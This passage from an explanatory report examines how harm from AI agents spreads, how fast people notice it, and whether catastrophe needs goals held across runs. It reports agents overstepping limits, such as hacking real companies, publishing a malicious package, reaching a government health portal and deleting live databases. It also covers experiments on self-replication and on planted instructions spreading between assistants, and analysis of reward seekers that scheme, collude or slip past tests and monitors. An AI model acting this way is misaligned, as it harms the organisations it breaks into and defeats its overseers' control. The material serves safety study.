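In the best-documented case of an agent's output spreading after its run, OpenAI's long-running model violated its instructions by publishing a training method. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but six successive record entries, which brought the number of training steps from 3,030 down to 2,890, all cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus found the submission, used the method and credited it.

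The people and the other model wanted a record, and the method helped, so they didn't need to share the first model's goal. Some of the six may have learned it from an earlier record instead of the original page. If so, removing the page even sooner would have made little difference to them.

The method was useful and harmless, so the case shows only how information spreads beyond the control of the people who release it. Secrets can spread just as fast without an agent. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included the source code of its Claude Code tool in a public software package, and Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026) reports that developers copied roughly 512,000 lines of it within hours.

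A leak does less lasting harm if the owner can make the copies useless, which is possible with passwords but not with medical records or a method for making a pathogen. Many of the things agents took in the 2026 incidents were replaceable, as passwords are. By 26 September, OpenAI had told more than 100 outside organisations that its models may have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, and the activity included using exposed credentials. Some agents also used public wiki pages as message boards, and someone later had to clean up the pages.

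### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six runs, about one in 23,500, Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The models were looking for a flag in a fictional network. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

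Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

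Only the remaining run left behind something that could spread. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to a place the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

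Anthropic reports no victims beyond the 15, so R was effectively zero. With R at 0.8, the total would have reached 75. Leaving the package up longer would have added downloads, but at least some of the early ones came from automated scanners, so the 15 in the first hour don't reliably predict how many would have followed.

The deeper intrusion into the security company did need goal-directed work. The package delivered the credentials, and the model, which was still running, deliberately used them. If the run had ended when the package was published, the company would still have had to replace the stolen credentials, but, going by the published account, it would not have had an intruder.

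Nobody noticed the incidents in time to intervene. The earliest date from April, Anthropic started its review on 23 July, and the two organisations it could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and none tried to copy itself elsewhere.

### Models that copy themselves

The tasks in RepliBench, AISI's test of self-copying skills, cover getting money and computing power, stealing model weights, setting up a copy on new machines and keeping it running there. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to set up copies and to keep access to the machines. The models did the tasks separately and in simplified settings, so by AISI's reasoning, a model that fails them probably can't copy itself, but one that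 passes them all might still be unable to.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested most of the steps together. They told agents to break into a prepared server and set up a working AI model there, along with the software that makes it an agent. The models with private weights could not copy themselves, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model with public weights.

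| Model | Released | What it copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
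| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting those runs lowers its rate to 15%.

In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction on a machine in Canada and then copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. Each new copy received the original instruction along with the weights and attacked the next server, so no copy needed a lasting goal of its own, and the model didn't need to be consistent across runs.

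At about 54 minutes a step, a model would spread far more slowly than Slammer, even if every copy kept making new ones and always found a target. The table gives the time each would need to grow from one case to about 1,000. It uses a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red, a 2001 worm that Moore and colleagues use for comparison.

| What spreads | Doubling time | Time from 1 to about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
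| SQL Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 6 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B, if every copy kept copying | 54 minutes | 9 hours |

Size explains part of the difference. Slammer fit in a single small packet, while the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much.

Whether R, the average number of successors per copy, would exceed 1 depends on how many attempts each copy gets. When Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B in a chain, it succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, which takes less than a day at an hour per attempt. The researchers cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, which would allow 240 attempts and about 14 successors.

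Copies also keep the original's safety training. The model refused 327 of 421 times at the third step, so only 1.4% of all attempts succeeded. Even at that rate, a copy would need only about 70 hours to produce one successor.

Finding targets, not time, is probably the main obstacle for these models. Air and colleagues built the servers themselves, gave each one a single easy weakness and no defences, and told the agent where to find it. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that are reachable, poorly protected and equipped with the expensive graphics processors a real target would need, but they did not test this. With few targets, R could easily stay below 1 outside the laboratory.

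Agents that can replicate may not try to. AISI measured a rise in replication skills from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but Air and colleagues note that it saw no spontaneous attempts. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of servers and were under operational pressure. This fits the earlier evidence that an obstacle to an assigned task can be enough of a motive.

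Copying a file of weights produces an exact duplicate, so a goal stored in the weights stays the same from copy to copy. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that perfect copies give evolution no variation to select from. In its experiments, a model instead writes a program that trains its successor, though most of these experiments use tiny models, with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters.

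### Messages that pass from agent to agent

An agent can also spread a goal without copying itself, by leaving text that leads other agents to adopt the goal and pass it on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls malicious instructions that spread this way "cascading infection". In the work by Das and colleagues described earlier, saved notes carried a harmful goal from one session to the next. Newer experiments follow such text over many hand-overs, or hops.

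Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used an automated search to develop messages promoting a cause, such as protecting whales, one country's dominance, or the supremacy of AI over people. They planted each message in one agent of a six-agent coding team. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model were susceptible to AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Harmful causes generally spread less well than harmless ones. Among agents that had adopted AI supremacy, the most serious action was probing the network around their test environment, which happened in only 1 of 20 trials.

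The researchers then had agents meet in pairs and wiped their contexts after each meeting, so a message could survive only in an agent's files. If each meeting passes the message on with probability p, the message tends to spread when an agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than five if p is 20%.

Many messages lost their harmful content as they passed between agents, though they kept spreading as readily as before. One that began by declaring artificial minds superior became, several hops later, an idle agent's offer to write monitoring scripts. Another, about American dominance, became a discussion of the computer's operating system. A few messages kept most of their content over ten hops. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

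*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports higher rates in a more ordinary setting. Each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory, and the assistants interacted only by reading and writing files that their users passed around. The researchers hid an instruction in one file and counted how many assistants ended up with its goal in memory. The average share was 38% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% for Kimi K2.6, 85% for gpt-oss-120b and 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

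In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, assistants infected early on each passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, so R was above 1. R fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The number of infected assistants grew by roughly one every two time steps and did not double at regular intervals, because an assistant could pick up the goal only when its user happened to give it an infected file. The doubling formula would overestimate this kind of spread.

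More than half of the infected assistants (53%) infected no others, and the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. In one simulation, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't help much while such a file is still circulating, because the assistant can pick up the goal again. The file can keep spreading the goal without any agent maintaining it, though each new reader still has to act on it.

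These results depend on text that researchers refined through many trials. They needed 4,002 trial jobs to find an instruction that spread reliably among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, and gave up on xAI's Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version of the attack also required the attacker to keep an outside server running. An existing classifier recognised every infected memory from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. But agents may sometimes produce such text without an attacker. The paper cites a September report from OpenAI that self-copying instructions emerged during adversarial training of OpenAI's models, with no effect outside simulated tools.

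Projections from these experiments to the whole internet are much less certain. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. For the most compliant model, 84% of contacts succeed, which gives R = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 and near-saturation within seven or eight cycles. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, 37% to 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. These results depend on the assumed five contacts; with one contact per cycle and no repeat contacts, R would be 0.84 and a single case would lead to about six in total. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the threshold has to be estimated for each deployment because it depends on contacts, shared causes of failure and controls that no single-step benchmark captures.

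### Which harms keep going

Self-copying software is the strongest case that a short run can be enough. Once released, it can spread without relying on any agent's memory, and it can finish spreading before a person has read the first alert. The agent needs a weakness that many machines share, and finding one may take much more work than releasing the software. The Slammer worm showed how fast such software can spread, but no agent is known to have caused a similar outbreak, so the likelihood of one is not well established.

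Published information also keeps spreading without the agent, but only among people or agents that have a use for it. That makes a dangerous technique worse than most stolen files, since changing a password doesn't make it less useful to a few determined readers. For this kind of harm, R matters less than whether even one of those readers gets a copy.

Harm that depends on persuading further agents seems the most likely to die out. Each time the text passes to another agent, it may lose its harmful content, be refused by the model or be flagged by a warning, and so far the versions that persist have come from deliberate optimisation. Copies of a model lie somewhere in between. They keep their instructions exactly, but every step requires skilled work on a new target, so a shortage of suitable machines can end the chain even if no copy loses its goal.

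## Can a run be stopped before the harm is irreversible?

Premise 4 is that nobody stops the run before the point of no return. Stopping a run takes time, because somebody has to notice that something is wrong and then act. People can prevent the harm only if

N + R < P

where N is the time from the start of the harmful conduct until a person or a program notices it, R is the time the response takes, and P is the time from the same start to the point of no return.

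A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds with a single command. Even a founder watching the screen could not have intervened in time, because stopping the agent after it had sent the command would not have cancelled the command. Only a check before the command was sent could have prevented the deletion.

The attack on Hugging Face was much slower. About 63 hours passed between an agent posting working credentials and agents downloading private source code. If staff had noticed after 24 hours and needed two more to shut the agents out, they would have protected the source code with about 37 hours to spare. They would still have been too late to protect the internal data that a server disclosed after 19 hours. A long intrusion can cause irreversible harm at several points, and the earliest may come on the first day.

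### Asking a person before each action

Many coding agents ask the user to approve a command before running it. A careful user can then stop even a deletion that takes nine seconds before it starts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people read these requests.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the answer. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action before it happens, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

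The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier let through. It follows that both blocked another 137 commands and both allowed 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone, so the human check would have added almost nothing.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline matters more in longer runs, which produce more prompts. An agent that takes 40 seconds per action, as assumed earlier, would reach its fiftieth prompt after 33 minutes if it asked every time. In a four-hour run with 360 actions, the user would make the other 310 decisions at the stage where testers blocked about 5% of dangerous commands. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts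 but reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work. People apparently do read what they are approving when they have one substantial decision to make.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and they might have been more careful with their own company's database. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic does not say how many testers reached 50 prompts, so the 5% may come from a small group.

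The commands were also blatant, which probably helped the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test covered 128 scenarios and 253 actions, and the classifier missed 115 of the 142 actions that went too far, or 81%. One reason was that it did not check file edits. The 89% and the 81% are compatible, because an obviously destructive command is easier to recognise than one that deletes slightly more than the user meant. Agents that harm people while pursuing an assigned task may often issue ambiguous commands.

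Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

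### Reading the whole run

Checking each action separately can miss a harm that consists of many acceptable-looking steps. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the run as it develops and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. Pausing makes R in the stopping condition almost zero. If the user is asleep when the alert arrives, working time is lost, but the agent does nothing further until the user responds.

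To test the system, OpenAI recreated a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't report the rates, the number of cases or the false alarms, so an outsider can't tell whether "considerably more" means going from 10% to 30% or from 50% to 95%. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the reruns, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect.

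The replay also tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had led OpenAI to build them, so it is weak evidence about how they would handle new kinds of misbehaviour. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, but it timed out before running. That is low severity only if judged by the result rather than the attempt, and the result could have been worse on a machine running something important.

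### How long it took to notice the Medicare access

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the model first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run instructions on the server by sending them through the public reporting page, without a password.

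It did this on 18 June American time, between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
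| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the access only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. It then took 29 days to email the agency, using an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours until the daily check. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

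The delay did little harm this time. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. But if the model had copied such records to a public place, the harm would have been irreversible within the hour, about 54 days before OpenAI knew. Late discovery also made the damage harder to assess. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved, in a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

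Noticing was slow in the other incidents of 2026 too. It took about three days at AISI, nine at OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, and roughly three months at Anthropic for the earliest break-in. AISI then needed only about an hour to stop its runs, so its delay came far more from noticing (N) than from stopping (R). These cases became news, and runs stopped within a minute seldom do, so typical noticing times may be shorter. Incidents that nobody has noticed are also missing from these figures.

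OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare access and paged staff for urgent review. There is some evidence of improvement. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, the company alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days in the Medicare case. That would have been soon enough to limit a slow intrusion, but would make no difference to a deletion or a leak. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company would now report breaches even with partial information, and that it was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

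### Longer runs give more chances to notice

Someone who doubts that long runs are especially dangerous can point out that a harm with many steps can be caught at any of them. If an observer notices each step with chance p, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of k steps is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table uses the testers' two rates and a much lower one, with the 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack as the longest case:

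| Chance of noticing each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 28% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 81% |
| 17% | 17% | 84% | 99.7% |

Even an inattentive observer would probably catch a 32-step attack. The same observer has only one chance to catch a one-step deletion, however long the run has lasted, so slow harms may become easier to stop while fast ones do not.

These figures are too optimistic because they assume independence, and a person who approves the first suspicious command without reading it will probably do the same with the next. The calculation also assumes that somebody is looking, and that person has to notice early enough to respond. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could eventually reconstruct what the model had done from its own records, but nobody had read them for almost eight weeks.

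Data on how people supervise agents gives the objection some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let it work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. These users were mostly at their keyboards, though. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was around 45 minutes in January 2026, so the data can't show how well people supervise overnight runs.

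The same study found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 80% of the sampled actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. At that rate, a run of 360 actions would contain about three irreversible ones, and a person could carefully read an approval prompt for each. The rate is rough because Claude classified each action on its own, without seeing the customer's wider system. Some of the actions may also have been simulated.

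Faster agents leave defenders less time to stop slow harms. AISI's simulated attack takes a human expert about 20 hours, but an agent might need only minutes or a few hours. An automatic check on each action still has 32 chances to catch the attack, because it runs at every step. A security team that reviews its alerts every morning has one chance to catch the human's attack and probably none to catch the agent's.

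### Moving the point of no return

Since N is hard to shorten, companies can instead lengthen P. The simplest way is to delay the harmful step. Abdelwahab, writing on the blog of Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, explains that people who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it. The agent had used the API, the route for programs, which deleted data immediately. That behavior was meant for trusted scripts. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours on both routes. This is enough time for a company that loses its live database and notices within minutes, but it is less help if an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter.

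Backups allow more time only if the same command can't delete them too. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume, the storage that holds a database, also deletes all its backups. Its monthly backups are kept for three months. If someone deletes rows but leaves the volume alone, the last good monthly copy is up to 30 days old at that point, so it expires roughly two to three months later. The Medicare access took 54 days to come to light, which would have been just soon enough to restore from such a copy.

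Backups can't help if the data disappeared before the oldest one was made. This happened to a Railway customer who asked for help in the forum thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*. Railway's staff found that every backup was a copy of an empty database, though they recovered the data another way. A recovery method that works for one deletion may also not work for another. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted part of a live database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS got. Railway's staff replied that the two cases were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot when that happens.

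Software can also save a copy of the data it affects just before each risky action. *Parallax* (2026) proposes this for overwriting or deleting files, changing configurations and writing to databases. It recommends human approval for actions the method can't undo, such as sending an email, publishing a message or making a request to an outside service. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that the ability to undo an agent's actions is the rarest of the capabilities it examines, and that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments is rarer still. The information needed to undo an action has to be recorded when the agent acts, and most systems don't record it.

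It's also hard to say in advance which actions can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Their ratings disagreed with the labels supplied with the tools for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Their ratings are drafts, and only 75 of the 148 ratings that a reviewer approved with AI help matched them. In their experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on what the software had saved beforehand, what had changed since, and which recovery route people used. A company that wants a person to read only the three irreversible actions in a run therefore needs a reliable way to find them.

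Limits on permissions reduce the harm an agent can do before anybody responds. When harm builds up steadily, the loss is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by N + R. An agent that can make one payment of up to $5,000 an hour can lose at most $120,000 if people take a day to notice and stop it. Such a limit lets a company work out its worst case beforehand and survive a slow response. Knight Capital had no working limit of this kind. OpenAI is stricter in its research environments, where it blocks live internet access and gives models cached copies of web pages instead.

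Agents often have far wider permissions than their task needs. @IT, a Japanese technology site, reports that an Amazon engineer used the company's Kiro coding agent to fix a minor bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. The agent, which had an operator's permissions, decided the best approach was to delete the live environment and rebuild it, and this took the tool down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to monitor the agent.

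Such limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but says someone has to configure each new capability. Many users remove the limits they have. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that in practice let it run any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on.

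## Which harms still need a goal held across many runs?

Some aims take far longer than any run. An AI system pursuing lasting control over a company, or over something much larger, might need months to gather money, computing power and access, and would then have to keep them while their owners tried to get them back. Before that, it would have to pass its developer's tests, because a model that fails them may never reach users.

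Each test and each day's work begins in a fresh context, so the same aim would have to appear every time. A run without it might report what the others had done, as Tuesday's agent did with the hidden account. This is the best argument that catastrophe requires consistency across runs. Scheming provides that consistency because the aim is in the weights. Without scheming, a longer run, more instances or a spreading effect would have to substitute for that consistency.

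### Gathering resources and keeping them

Running more instances can speed up the gathering, but it can't shorten a required wait. A hundred instances could register a hundred companies in an afternoon, but none could give those companies the two years of accounts that a bank wants to see. Some later run has to have access to the plan and continue it.

A model might seek resources across many runs without keeping the same final goal. More money, more computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any task, so the model might rediscover their value in every run, even if its tasks changed daily.

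Runs with different tasks gather resources for different purposes, and each may use up what the last one saved. Suppose a plan needs 40 hidden accounts, an agent can create 10 a day, and defenders close a fifth of the existing ones each day. A single run that creates accounts every day has 10 after the first day, 18 after the second and 42 after the eighth. A series of one-day runs reaches 40 just as fast if every run continues the work. If only every second run adds accounts, the total never exceeds about 28, and if only every tenth does, it never exceeds about 11.

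A standing task, such as keeping a service online, could make all the runs contribute. Saved notes can also pass a goal from one run to the next, though they often failed to in the experiments by Das and colleagues.

Keeping resources is harder than gathering them because it never ends, and a run that has stopped can't guard anything. Copies could take turns, as in the experiment where each new copy of Qwen3.6-27B received the original instruction, but they would face people who change passwords, disconnect machines and learn from each attempt. An agent would no longer need to guard its resources only if nobody were left who could take them back, and a harm that large would need much more preparation.

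Agents that become able to do months of work might also acquire a constant goal in the process. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, presents two opposing views on this, using the example of an AI system that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning. One writer argues that the system must have learned, in thousands of situations, to notice what it lacks and get it, and that it would probably do the same by stealing access to extra processors. The writer's reason is that a truly new project contains more than ten steps that are less like the system's training than such a theft would be. The other writer thinks the system could plan well within research and never consider breaking into a server, even if it knew how. This second writer couldn't refute the point about the ten steps but wasn't convinced by it.

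In *1a3orn's Shortform*, 1a3orn doubts that systems become more consistent as they become more capable. People become more capable by earning money or befriending the powerful, and more consistent by reflecting at length on what they want, and these can interfere with each other. A commenter replied that "Coherency isn't demanded by minds, it's demanded by tasks," since any process that completes a long task has to keep aiming at it. 1a3orn found this more plausible, but pointed out that consistency within a run gives little reason to expect consistency in the weights. If that is right, training on longer tasks would produce the consistency needed for harm within one run, but not the consistency across runs needed for a plan lasting months.

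### Models that want reward

A 2026 post compares on-episode and beyond-episode reward seekers to examine how much the scope of a model's goal matters. Unlike an on-episode seeker, a beyond-episode seeker wants reward for a larger "self", such as every instance with the same weights.

An on-episode seeker could take over within a single episode, or by making a deal with instances in other episodes, each of which wants reward only for itself. It has no reason to hide to reach deployment, because it loses nothing if developers withdraw it after the episode. Beyond-episode seekers would probably cooperate across instances, might evade detection, and would be harder to satisfy with anything developers could offer. The post treats them as essentially schemers.

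Its authors give these tentative credences for near-future models:

| Type of reward seeker | Credence | Response to training |
|---|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% | seeks reward now, which is what training favours |
| Beyond-episode, guards its goal | 25% | gives up some reward for other episodes so that training doesn't change its goal |
| Beyond-episode, doesn't guard its goal | 20% | acts on its goal, and survives if training doesn't penalise this |

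The figures add up to 100% because they assume the model is a reward seeker. They don't cover how likely that is, so the 25% isn't an estimate of how likely a developer is to release a schemer.

A model may start out with the larger self, which spans all its instances, because the text it learns from refers to an AI system by a single name and developers then train one character into every instance. Reinforcement learning pushes the other way when episodes affect one another. In a method called confessions, a model does a task and then earns reward in a separate episode for describing honestly how it did it. A model with goals beyond the episode might hide its cheating so that developers wouldn't fix the loophole, and it would then score lower. Similarly, when instances share a codebase but each earns reward for its own part, training discourages them from helping one another.

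A model could survive this pressure by guarding its goal, but the authors don't expect near-future models to be very good at that. They also think a model's sense of self changes easily. Both types pursue reward, so training might turn one into the other with only a small change to the weights.

This similarity also makes the 55% less reassuring. Because the two types act almost identically within an episode, drifting towards the larger self doesn't reduce reward, and the model has no reason to resist it. Notes from other instances could encourage the drift. A model could then pass its tests as an on-episode seeker and become a beyond-episode seeker in use, although continued training during use might reverse this.

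There is little direct evidence on whether models care about episodes other than their own. Researchers trained a model to cheat, then asked it to write a prompt for detecting cheating, and it reasoned about how to weaken the detector without being obvious. The detector would never have checked that episode, so the model seemed to care about other ones. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single instance.

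Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, extends the analysis to models that want something close to reward. The reasoning is that wanting to do well in training is a simple goal that works everywhere in training. A schemer also needs the thought that doing well now serves a later aim, and that thought might fade because training never uses it. Carlsmith describes two ways a model could still end up with a beyond-episode goal. It might develop one for unrelated reasons, or training might favour one because it makes the model try harder to score well.

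One of Redwood's types cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end, so every action has the same return and this type of AI behaves just like an on-episode reward seeker. But if the rewards for different actions conflict, the actions within a single run can work against one another. Redwood Research thinks a takeover in one action is nearly impossible, but it doesn't find the difficulty of cooperating across actions very reassuring.

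Another type, the deployment influence-seeker, has the goal of being the model used after release. It gives up reward to stay deployed and hides anything that might get it withdrawn. It is the closest of these types to a schemer, but its goal covers the period in which developers choose between models, not the next few decades.

The risk from an on-episode seeker depends mostly on how long it believes its episode is. An agent that earns its reward after building one training environment probably can't take over in time, but Redwood Research considers a takeover much more plausible if the agent regards its whole deployment as one episode. An episode can also include several transcripts that share a reward, so a developer that rewards a hundred runs for their joint result may give them a common goal even if none of them is scheming. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research's 2026 follow-up,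 instead recommends using many agents with narrow tasks and small budgets. They pose less risk than one agent with a task like advancing the frontier of AI, though they would probably collaborate less well.

Promises could also replace a common goal. One ambitious instance could offer the others a reward for helping it take control. Redwood Research argues that they would probably believe the offer if a takeover looked feasible, because keeping the promise would require so little of the winner, even though it would have no selfish reason to do so. People outside the company could make such offers too. Developers largely control the rewards in training, but Redwood Research notes elsewhere that they can't prevent someone else from offering competing ones from a distance.

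### Why tests might not catch it

Companies test a model many times before releasing it, so if it would do serious harm whenever it had the chance, some of those tests should show it. To pass them all, such a model would have to behave well on purpose every time, which takes a goal that stays the same from one test to the next. By this argument, testing would catch a model without such a goal before it could do much damage.

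The argument works when tests resemble use. Suppose that 1% of 100-hour runs contain a serious violation. The table gives the chance that a developer sees at least one, depending on when violations occur:

| Tests | Equally likely at any hour | Only after hour 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tests of 4 hours | 33% | 0% |
| 300 tests of 100 hours | 95% | 95% |

Many short tests are enough if violations can happen at any time, because then only the total number of test hours matters. But if violations happen only in agents that have been stuck for most of a day, four-hour tests will never reveal them, even if the model hides nothing. OpenAI's earlier tests missed failures in its long-running model, which is some evidence that this happens.

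The 300 full-length tests take 30,000 hours of running time, compared with 4,000 for the short ones, and may still miss rare behaviour. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, 300 full-length tests have a 26% chance of catching at least one, and a 95% chance would require 3,000 tests. A company whose customers started 20,000 such runs would expect about 20 violations. If the harm is irreversible, retraining after the first violation may come too late.

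Developers could also test for the goal itself. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, they truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated system, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. An on-episode seeker should accept, since it doesn't care if developers take that control away later, while an influence-seeker should refuse. But the model might suspect a trick, and if developers train it against accepting, it may only learn not to believe them.

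Repeated testing can change which models get through. If tests catch 80% of 70 candidate models that pursue goals only within the episode, and 10% of 10 candidates that protect a longer-term goal, 14 of the first group and 9 of the second survive. The share of the dangerous second group rises from one in eight to almost two in five. Redwood Research expects this kind of selection to be a main source of risk, because developers under competitive pressure may prefer to train away the warning signs.

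Even perfect tests cover only the model that developers tested, and Redwood Research argues that a model's motives may change during deployment. One instance might take up an ambitious goal by chance, after an impossible task, or while covering up an earlier lie, and pass it on to others through memory files, chat channels or further training. Redwood Research cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a while often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, as a case of an accidental trait spreading. An ambitious goal might need to arise only once, though each new instance that read about it would still have to be persuaded to adopt it.

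Safety researchers often assume that a model is hostile in every action, and let a team of attackers choose all of its actions. Redwood Research proposes giving the attackers only a small, perhaps random, share of the actions and testing whether they can spread a harmful goal to the rest. This would directly measure whether one bad run can have the same effect as a harmful goal in the weights.

### Will companies join their work into one enormous run?

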